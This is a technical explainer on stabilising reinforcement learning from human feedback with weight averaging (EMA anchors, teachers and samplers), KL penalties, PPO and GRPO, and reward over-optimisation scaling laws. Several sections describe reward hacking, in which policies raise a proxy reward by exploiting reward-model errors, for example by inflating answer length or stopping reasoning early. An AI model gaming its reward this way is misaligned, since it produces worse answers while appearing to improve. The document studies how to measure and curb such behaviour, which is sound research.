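# Averaging policy weights and ranking rewards to stabilise reinforcement learning from human feedback

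## What makes reinforcement learning from human feedback unstable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it where people can recognise a good response but nobody can write a rule for one. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of post-training, the phase that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

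Reinforcement learning from human feedback can be unstable. Training can drift, the model can start producing gibberish, or it can learn to earn high rewards for bad answers. Two remedies that add little computation are keeping a running average of the model's weights and replacing reward scores with their ranks. Which problems each can fix depends on where in the pipeline they start.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

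The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model to imitate written examples of good answers. The remaining steps start from the resulting model. From here on, the model being trained is called the policy, written π(y | x), which is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

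Human comparisons are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first applications to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, after finding that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of these four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% about summaries.

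Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives each response a single number r(x, y). The standard way to connect these numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For each pair, training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one.

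### What a reward score means

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x does not change the loss, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than a response that scores 1 on another, and no comparison in the data would reveal this. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 over the initial policy's responses. That fixes one constant for the whole model but does not remove the offsets between prompts.

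Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1.1 corresponds to people choosing the better response 75% of the time, a gap of 4.6 to 99% and a gap of 6.9 to 99.9%. Telling the last two apart would take hundreds of judgements on the same pair, but a preference dataset typically holds one or a few. The problem is worse if labellers never disagree, because any strictly increasing transformation of the true scores then predicts the same labels, and the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens (0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4). The data therefore determine which response scores higher, but the size of the gap depends heavily on incidental factors such as how long training ran.

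### The penalised objective

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. It measures how far the policy has moved from the anchor π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalised. Ziegler and colleagues argued that the penalty keeps responses varied and holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the writing coherent and on topic.

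This objective has an exact optimum:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The arbitrary offset c(x) cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) alike. The gaps do not cancel, and the formula exponentiates them. With β = 0.1, a response that leads another by one point gains a factor of about 22,000 in relative probability; a lead of two points gives about 485 million. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, but they head towards it, and its shape rests on the feature of the scores that comparisons determine least well.

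### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

The usual optimisers are policy-gradient methods. They sample responses, assign each one an advantage, and change the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, averages (r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x) over sampled responses, where b is a baseline and r(x, y) − b is the advantage. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected update unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses, but it can greatly change the noise. For example, if all responses to a prompt score between 5.0 and 5.2, an update without a baseline pushes strongly towards every sampled response, and the preferences among them appear only as small differences between these large pushes. A common variant sets b to the average reward of the other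 responses to the same prompt.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch and limits how far they move the policy. It computes the ratio ρ = π(y | x)/π_old(y | x), where π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), in practice token by token. The gradient is zero once a response with positive advantage A has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, or one with negative advantage less than 1 − ε times as likely. The baseline used to compute the advantage comes from a critic, an additional network that predicts the reward still to come. Clipping limits each update relative to the most recent policy, but many small updates in one direction can still carry the policy far from its start. The KL penalty penalises this total distance.

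Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of G responses to one prompt and computes z-scores:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (s + δ),

where s is the group's standard deviation and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's offset, and dividing by s removes its scale. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran into the second effect: they had added a bonus that doubled the reward of every correct answer in some groups, and the normalisation cancelled it almost exactly. Another consequence is that scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 produce practically the same advantages as scores of 0, 1 and 2. A trivial difference trains the policy as hard as a large one, and Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the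 division for this reason. The relative spacing of scores within a group survives z-scoring; rank transforms discard it.

### Noise, drift and reward hacking

"Instability" is a loose word here, and it covers at least three troubles that need separate measurements.

Gradients can be noisy because an update based on a handful of sampled responses differs from the one an unlimited sample would give. Researchers can measure this noise by freezing the policy, drawing many batches and computing the variance of the gradients. Small groups, missing baselines and a poor critic all increase it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, observed an erratic critic loss in ordinary PPO runs and traced it to very large rewards, which in their account lead to unreliable advantages and over-aggressive updates. Randomness also makes runs hard to repeat. Ziegler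 and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β automatically, by at most 2% per update, to hold the KL at a target. Sampling noise has no preferred direction, so with a perfect reward model a noisy run would still move towards better answers on average, only more slowly.

Drift is the policy's movement away from the initial model. Researchers usually measure it by KL divergence and by perplexity, which reflects how improbable the policy's text is under a reference language model. In the extreme case, the policy collapses and repeats itself, switches languages, fills its answers with special characters, or gives nearly the same response every time. Less extreme drift is not necessarily harmful, since a policy has to move to improve. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret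 Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs for reasoning that succeeded with no KL penalty.

Neither kind of gauge detects reward hacking. The policy raises the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, by exploiting errors in the reward model, and the training curve looks as healthy as in a successful run. Detecting reward hacking requires a gold reward, a more trusted measure that training does not optimise, such as a much larger reward model, a strong AI judge or human evaluation. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with plain PPO and tracked how often the judge DeepSeek-V3 preferred its answers to those of the SFT model. The proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass through the data, the policy won 0.37% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where parity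 is 50%, and its answers had more than doubled in length.

That run probably had more than one problem. Fu and colleagues' reward fix helped less under GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise, and they take this as a sign that critic instability contributed to the damage. Because these problems can occur together, a method that lowers gradient variance or KL may not have reduced reward hacking, and only a gold measure can show whether it did.

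### The over-optimisation curves

In the classic measurement of reward hacking, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and measured the gold scores of its responses. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

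In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times as large. The reinforcement learning formula breaks down near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly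 better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Steadier gradients do not fix this problem. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would make the expected gold score rise rather than fall, though only by the fraction Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the proxy's rise.

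Their finding on the KL penalty matters most for any remedy that works through the anchor. With a proxy and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably raising the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their gold model was also a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between such a model and what people want.

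Later work has mostly accepted the rise and fall and studied what determines it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, which suggests that the logarithm is more a convenient fit than a law.

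In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They show mathematically that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL. By this formula, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

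A more accurate reward model is not necessarily safer to optimise against. Raychev and colleagues used language models as judges and treated a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. However, the two kinds of judge also differed in how they had learned to judge. In one run against a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points (a scale computed from wins and losses) and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

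Collecting new comparisons between rounds of training can reduce over-optimisation, but it doesn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most gains levelled off after the third, and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

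The evidence on the KL penalty is more mixed. When Fu and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the win rate improved. But they compared runs after equal amounts of training, and a penalty that only kept the policy at an earlier point on the same curve would give the same result. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that the penalty steadily raised gold reward only close to the initial policy, whereas a method that keeps the policy to responses resembling the reward model's training data avoided over-optimisation at larger KL distances. The relation between KL and gold reward can therefore change with the method, even if the ordinary penalty does little to improve it. The choice of anchor, the policy from which the penalty measures distance, also seems to matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates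 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reported that periodically resetting the anchor to the current policy worked better than keeping it fixed, whether the penalty in the fixed-anchor runs stayed constant or weakened over time.

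## What is an averaged policy, and where in training can it be used?

Resetting the anchor to the current policy moves it in jumps. The anchor moves more smoothly if it is instead a running average of the policy's weights, which changes slowly. The averaged weights are themselves a working policy that can generate responses and assign probabilities to them, so they could also be used elsewhere in training.

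### The update and its memory

An exponential moving average (EMA) blends the policy's new weights θ into the stored average after each training step:

θ_ema ← η θ_ema + (1 − η) θ.

The decay rate η lies between 0 and 1, and the average normally starts as a copy of the initial weights θ_0. After t updates it equals

θ_ema = (1 − η)(θ_t + η θ_(t−1) + … + η^(t−1) θ_1) + η^t θ_0.

With η = 0.99, the newest policy contributes 1% of the average, and each older one contributes slightly less than the one after it. A policy's share halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 updates. The average age of the contributions is η/(1 − η) = 99 updates, which is longer than the half-life because much older policies still contribute small amounts.

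These figures understate the initial model's weight in short runs. At η = 0.99, it still makes up 40% of the average after 90 updates, though less than 1% after 500. How far back the average reaches also depends on how often it is updated. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) recommends η = 0.99 but applies the update only every ten training steps, which raises the average age to about 1,000 steps.

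### How much noise averaging removes

Suppose that each θ_t is a fixed value plus independent noise with variance σ². The variance of the average is then

σ²(1 − η)²(1 + η² + η⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − η)/(1 + η).

For η = 0.99 the factor is about 0.005, so the standard deviation of the noise shrinks 14-fold. A plain average of 199 policies would reduce the noise by the same amount.

Real training noise is not independent in this way. Each policy is the previous one plus a small step, so successive policies share most of their errors. If errors k updates apart have correlation ρ^k, the variance factor becomes

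(1 − η)/(1 + η) × (1 + ηρ)/(1 − ηρ).

This is 0.087 at ρ = 0.9, 0.5 at ρ = 0.99, and 1 at ρ = 1, where averaging removes nothing.

Reward hacking is close to this last case. If the reward model overrates long answers, every recent policy has moved towards long answers, so the errors do not cancel. The average is still less affected than the current policy, but only because it lags behind. When the weights move steadily in one direction, the average trails them by 99 updates, so an earlier checkpoint would give much the same protection.

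### Where the idea comes from

Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky analysed averaging for noisy gradient methods in 1992. They took the plain average of all the weights visited during training. They proved that, if the steps shrink slowly enough, this average approaches the optimum at the best possible long-run rate, even though the individual weights keep fluctuating around it. An EMA gradually reduces the influence of the early weights, which suits neural networks better because those weights are usually poor.

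Deep Q-learning uses a slow copy for another purpose. Its network predicts the future reward of an action, and the training target is the reward just received plus the network's prediction for the next state. If one network supplies both the prediction and the target, every update also shifts the target, and errors can compound. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing system therefore computed its targets with a separate "target network", a copy refreshed only periodically. Many later methods instead use an EMA of the network's weights.

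Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola applied the same technique to image classification with few labels in 2017. In their method, called mean teacher, a student network learns to match the predictions of its own averaged copy on unlabelled images. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) describes an EMA anchor as a mean teacher, because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the averaged policy's probabilities.

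### Why the average of two networks can be a working network

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two networks is not guaranteed to produce a useful one. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the two units reverses the sign of every weight but leaves the function the same. Averaging the original and swapped weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

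Policies from one training run rarely have this problem, because their weights are close together. Over short distances the output is nearly linear in the weights, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the outputs, with an error that grows as the square of the distance. Over longer distances, the justification is the empirical finding that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained start often have linear mode connectivity, which means that performance stays high at every point on the straight line between their weights. Networks trained from different random starts usually do not have this property.

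Averaging should therefore fail when the policy moves far during the recent updates that make up most of the average, for example because the learning rate is high or η is very close to 1. A single bad update can also disrupt the average. If one update moves the weights a hundred times further than usual, a 1% share of that error is as large as a normal step, and it takes 69 updates to halve. Averaging is safe when the weights are close together, but Ramé and colleagues note that weights from a single run are too similar for averaging to gain much, so WARP also merges policies from separate runs.

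Averaging the weights of several reward models, as in WARM (weight averaged reward models), is a different technique because it changes the proxy reward, not the policy.

### What each use costs

The table compares each use with a run that already has a KL penalty and stores a fixed anchor.

| Use of the average | Extra weights to store | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | One copy, which can sit in CPU memory | None |
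| KL anchor | None, as it takes the place of the fixed anchor | None |
| Centre of PPO's clipping | One copy on the GPU | One for each batch in a gradient step |
| Reset point | One copy, which can sit in CPU memory | None |
| Teacher | One copy on the GPU | None beyond those that any teacher needs |
| Sampler | One copy on the GPU | None, as some policy has to generate the responses anyway |

For a model with 7 billion parameters, one copy takes 14 GB at 16-bit precision and 28 GB at 32-bit. Using 16-bit precision can stop the average from moving, because the common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of a weight. With η = 0.99, each update closes 1% of the gap between the average and the policy, so the gap would have to reach 20–40% of the weight before the average moved. Fine-tuning rarely changes weights that much, so it is safer to keep the average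 at 32 bits.

### As the final model

Here the training loop never uses the average. The developer updates the average after every step and, at the end, evaluates or releases θ_ema instead of θ. This reduces noise, as described above, but doesn't change the policy's path through training, so any reward hacking still occurs. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to a policy that controls an image generator and reports steadier behaviour and better performance, but gives no figures for the difference.

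### As the KL anchor

In WARP's version, the policy and the anchor both start as the SFT model. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy π writes a response y to a prompt x.
2. The reward model scores it, and the KL term lowers the score to r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ema(y | x)].
3. A policy-gradient step updates θ.
4. The anchor moves 1% of the way towards the new θ (η = 0.99).

Zhang and Ba put the penalty in the loss at each token rather than in the reward, but their anchor works in the same way. In both versions, once the average has replaced the fixed anchor, the KL divergence in the training logs measures distance from a moving anchor, not drift from the initial model. Measuring that drift requires keeping the initial model too and running it on at least some of the responses.

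### As the centre of PPO's clipping

PPO's old policy π_old has two functions. Dividing by its probabilities corrects for the difference between the policy that generated the batch and the current one, and it is also the centre of the clipping range. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pointed out that only the correction needs the policy that generated the data. Any recent policy can serve as the centre. They called the two policies the behaviour policy and the proximal policy, and rewrote the objective as

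(π_prox/π_behav) · min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), with ρ = π/π_prox.

PPO-EWMA, their variant of PPO, uses an EMA as the proximal policy (EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average):

1. The behaviour policy generates a batch, and the critic helps to compute the advantages.
2. For each part of the batch, the averaged policy computes its probabilities, the optimiser takes one step on the objective above, and the average takes in the new weights.
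3. The current policy becomes the behaviour policy for the next batch.

A stored copy of the policy from a fixed number of steps ago would serve the same purpose, but it would require keeping every copy in between. With the default η = 0.889, the average mostly reflects recent weights, whose average age is eight updates.

Hilton and colleagues tested the idea on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. They first delayed the data artificially, so that the policy trained on older games. Ordinary PPO deteriorated after even a small delay. When they centred the clipping on a recent policy and used the correct behaviour policy in the ratio, performance held up until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 game steps. They concluded that clipping works by limiting how fast the policy changes, and that the policy's distance from the one that generated the data matters little.

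In a direct comparison, the EMA slightly improved results in all eight games that were not used to tune the decay rate, both for PPO and for phasic policy gradient (PPG), a related algorithm that trains its critic in separate phases. The additional forward passes increased computation by 30% for PPO and 2.3% for PPG, excluding the running of the games. This increase would probably be smaller for language models, where generating responses takes up much of the time. Procgen's rewards are the actual game scores, so these results are evidence about stability and efficiency but not about reward hacking. PPO-EWMA limits total drift no more than ordinary clipping does.

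### As a reset point

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, return the policy itself to the average:

1. The average starts at θ_0 and takes in the new weights after every training step.
2. Every n steps, the policy's weights are set back: θ ← θ_ema.
3. The average then returns to the initial model: θ_ema ← θ_0.
4. Training continues with the same critic.

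Noukhovitch and colleagues reset the policy to the average because resetting it to θ_0 can cause a large drop in performance. They describe the average as lying between the current policy and the initial one, but whether it does depends on how n compares with the average's memory. In their translation experiment, they used η = 0.99 and reset every 23,000 steps. By the formula above, the initial model's share is then practically zero, and the average lies only about 100 updates behind the policy. For the initial model to keep half the weight, η would have to be about 0.99997. Yet they saw a large recovery from drift at the first reset. Either the average moved more slowly than they describe, or much of the drift was noise that averaging removes.

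### As a teacher

Several methods from 2026 train a model to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) present in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a training step has four parts:

1. The policy, here the student, attempts a problem.
2. The teacher receives the same problem with additional information, such as an error message or a correct solution, and computes how probable each token of the student's attempt now is.
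3. The student's weights change to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights, an EMA of the student's, take in the new weights.

Without the average, the teacher would use the student's current weights. On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues found that this version reached 36.1% accuracy at best and eventually diverged. A teacher frozen at the initial weights reached 48.8%, and an EMA with η = 0.99 reached 49.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the benefit came from not using the current weights for the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher a demonstration instead of feedback. They also found that a teacher with the current weights diverged, but their EMA teacher clearly beat the frozen one.

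Faster averages have done worse. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained with SDPO on mathematics and tried update rates (1 − η) from 0 to 5%, of which 1% worked best. At 5%, the mean score on five benchmarks fell to 65.3%, below the untrained model's 67.4%, whereas a frozen teacher gave 71.9%. The score recovered to 71.8% when they instead moved the teacher 40% of the way to the student every ten steps, about as far as ten updates of 5% would move it. A full copy every ten steps gave 72.9%. On tool use, however, the frozen teacher was best and the 5% rate was competitive. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also found a fixed teacher better than an average with a 5% update rate. It attributes the damage to a feedback loop in which the student's growing confidence makes the teacher more confident, and training on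 that teacher makes the student more confident still.

An image-generation experiment in *PE-OPSD* (2026) fits this pattern. A decay rate of 0.999 worked best, 0.99 was slightly worse, and 0.9 badly damaged the images, while a frozen teacher levelled off early. The run lasted 500 steps, so if the average was updated once per step, the initial model's weights still made up 61% of the best teacher at the end.

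These experiments mostly measure accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, so they do not test whether an average protects against a flawed reward model. *LoopRPT* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It trains a language model that can repeat its internal computation several times before producing a token. Without a teacher, the model earned reward by stopping early, and its accuracy collapsed. A fixed teacher prevented the worst of this, and an EMA teacher did better still. But the run without a teacher also had no KL penalty or reward baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the teacher's effect.

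### As a sampler

The average can also generate the training data. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for image generators, uses a slowly updated copy of the policy to produce images. A reward function scores them, the current policy learns from the scores, and the copy then moves towards the current policy. When the decay rate η was 0, the current policy generated its own images, and training progressed quickly at first and then became unstable. With η = 0.9, training was slow. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same scheme with a decay rate that depends on the epoch. The drawback is that the policy learns from images it might no longer produce, and this mismatch grows as the copy lags further behind.

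## How does a moving anchor change the KL penalty?

With a fixed anchor, the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the initial model. If the anchor is an average of the policy's own weights, the penalty grows only as the policy moves away from its recent past. When the policy stops moving, the average catches up and the penalty falls to zero. Zhang and Ba modelled how the policy and such an anchor move together. Their model is crude but can be solved by hand, and it implies that an averaged anchor limits how fast the policy moves but doesn't limit how far it can go.

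### The lag equation

For two policies whose weights differ by a small vector δ, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ over the policy's own responses. It measures how much the response probabilities change when the weights move in each direction. A move of length d along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ produces a KL divergence of ½λd² nats, so λ is the curvature of the KL in that direction.

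The gradient of this expression is Fδ, which means that the penalty acts like a spring whose pull grows in proportion to the distance. Let δ_t = θ_t − θ_ema,t be the lag, the difference between the policy's weights and their average. One training step gives

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + αg_t − αβFδ_t,

where α is the learning rate, g_t is the gradient of the expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Meanwhile the average moves a share 1 − η of the way towards the policy. Subtracting the new average from the new weights gives the lag equation:

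δ_(t+1) = (ηI − αβF)δ_t + αg_t,

where I is the identity matrix. The average's own movement shrinks the old lag to a share η, the penalty removes a further αβF of it, and the reward gradient adds αg_t.

Zhang and Ba then assume that g and F change so slowly that they are practically constant over many steps. The equation now splits into a separate one for each eigenvector of F:

δ_(t+1) = χδ_t + αg, with χ = η − αβλ,

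where δ and g are the components along that eigenvector.

### Stability and oscillation

Whatever lag exists at the start is multiplied by χ at every step, so it dies out only if χ lies between −1 and 1. Since χ is never larger than η, the only danger is that it falls below −1, and this happens first in the direction with the largest curvature, λ_max. The stability condition is therefore

αβλ_max < 1 + η.

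If αβλ_max is at most η, the lag shrinks smoothly to zero. Between η and 1 + η, χ is negative in the most curved directions, so the penalty pulls the policy past the anchor and then back, overshooting by less each time. Above 1 + η, each overshoot is larger than the one before. For η = 0.99, oscillation begins when αβλ_max exceeds 0.99 and instability when it exceeds 1.99.

A fixed anchor is the special case η = 1, with a limit of 2. Averaging therefore hardly changes the stability limit, and a penalty too strong for the learning rate will cause instability with either anchor. An anchor only one step behind the policy (η = 0) halves the limit to 1. λ_max is hard to compute for a large model, but Zhang and Ba point out that it cannot exceed the average squared length of ∇log π, which a developer can estimate from samples. That bound is loose because it equals the sum of all the eigenvalues.

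### Speed and distance

With a constant gradient, the lag in each direction settles at

αg/(1 − η + αβλ).

From then on the policy and its average move at the same speed. The average covers a share 1 − η of the lag at each step, so the policy keeps moving at

αg(1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ) per step.

With a fixed anchor, the policy instead stops where the pull of the penalty balances the reward gradient, at a distance g/(βλ).

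Suppose αg = 1, so that the reward alone would move the policy by one unit per step, and 1 − η and αβλ are both 0.01. With a fixed anchor, the policy stops 100 units from the initial model. With an averaged anchor, the policy settles into moving half a unit per step, with the anchor 50 units behind it. The table shows the distance from the initial model over 9,000 steps, the length of WARP's main runs.

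| Training steps | No penalty | Fixed anchor | EMA anchor | Lag behind the EMA anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 72 | 43 |
| 500 | 500 | 99 | 275 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 525 | 50 |
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 4,525 | 50 |

For the first hundred steps, the two anchors have much the same effect. By step 500, the initial weights make up less than 1% of the average, so the penalty hardly depends on them. A moving anchor therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from where it started.

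The logged KL reflects only the anchor's lag behind the policy, so it stays flat from about step 300 while the policy moves 4,500 units away. In this model, the logged KL is proportional to the square of the policy's speed. A fall in it therefore means that the policy is slowing down, not that it is returning to the initial model.

The slowing also varies by direction. The policy moves at 91% of its unpenalised speed where αβλ = 0.001, but at only 9% where αβλ = 0.1. Unlike a lower learning rate, an averaged anchor therefore mainly slows movement in the directions where a small change in weights alters the responses most.

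### Where the constant-gradient model breaks down

A real reward gradient doesn't stay constant for 9,000 steps. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, with log-odds z in favour of the one that scores higher by Δr. If p is the probability of the higher-scoring response, the reward gradient is Δr·p(1 − p) and the curvature is p(1 − p). Both shrink as the policy becomes certain, but their ratio stays the same, so with a fixed anchor the policy still stops once z has risen by Δr/β. With an averaged anchor, z keeps rising, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

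The KL from the initial model also has an upper limit. If the policy comes to always give the same response, the KL is −log of the probability the initial model gives that response. This limit is high for long responses. For example, it is 347 nats for a 500-token response if the initial model gives each token a probability of one half.

The proxy reward may also have a peak. Suppose the gradient in the example falls steadily and reaches zero 300 units out. The fixed anchor now stops the policy after 75 units. With the averaged anchor, the policy can settle only where the lag is zero. The penalty is zero there, so the reward gradient must be zero too, and the policy goes the full 300 units, as it would with no penalty. Which anchor is better depends on where the gold reward peaks. If it peaks at 80 units, the fixed anchor is nearly ideal. If it peaks at 250, the fixed anchor stops the policy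 short of most of the available improvement, while a run with an averaged anchor can reach the peak if someone stops it there.

Other simplifications affect the numbers more than the conclusion. The equations leave out gradient noise and PPO-style clipping, which removes some gradients. Zhang and Ba train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so no single value of α applies to their runs. They also update the average every ten steps, whereas the equations update it at every step.

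### The case for letting the anchor move

A developer who uses a fixed anchor has to choose β in advance. If it is too high, the reward stops rising early. When Ramé and colleagues used a fixed anchor with β = 0.1, the proxy reward levelled off at about −0.62, and with β = 0.01 at about −0.46. With no penalty, the KL from the initial model reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. With their averaged anchor and β = 0.1, the reward did not level off in this way. They describe the anchor's effect as automatic annealing, a gradual weakening of the penalty without a schedule. In the worked example, a fixed anchor would need a β about 45 times smaller to let the policy settle 4,525 units out.

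Long training runs show the same problem. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, although β was only 0.0001. NVIDIA replaced the anchor with a recent copy of the policy whenever scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. After the first reset, the scores rose again with an otherwise unchanged setup. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's internal state, so the new anchor may not be the only cause of the recovery. The rewards came mostly from automatic checks of answers, so the recovery is evidence about stagnation, not about hacking of a learned reward model.

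Trust-region methods also provide a theoretical argument for using a recent anchor. These methods limit each update to a small KL divergence from the current policy, because improvement estimated from that policy's responses is reliable only for policies close to it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach to prove lower bounds on the improvement for language models. A recent anchor similarly limits how fast the policy changes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one with a reward that favours short reasoning, under which a policy that changes too fast learns to stop early and forgets how to reason.

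The lag equation gives a steady speed of approximately (1 − η)g/(βλ) in strongly curved directions. Dividing the gradient by the curvature in each direction gives the natural gradient, F⁻¹g, which is the direction of fastest improvement for a given small KL. But all these results describe improvement in the reward that training optimises, so if the reward model is wrong, a trust region makes the policy move more steadily towards exploiting its errors.

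Each step of mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods, maximises the estimated gain minus a divergence from the current point. With KL as the divergence, this amounts to training a policy to its optimum, making it the new anchor and repeating. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β), and the second gives π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) = π_0 exp(2r/β). After k rounds, the policy is the same as training once with the anchor fixed at π_0 and a KL coefficient of β/k would give.

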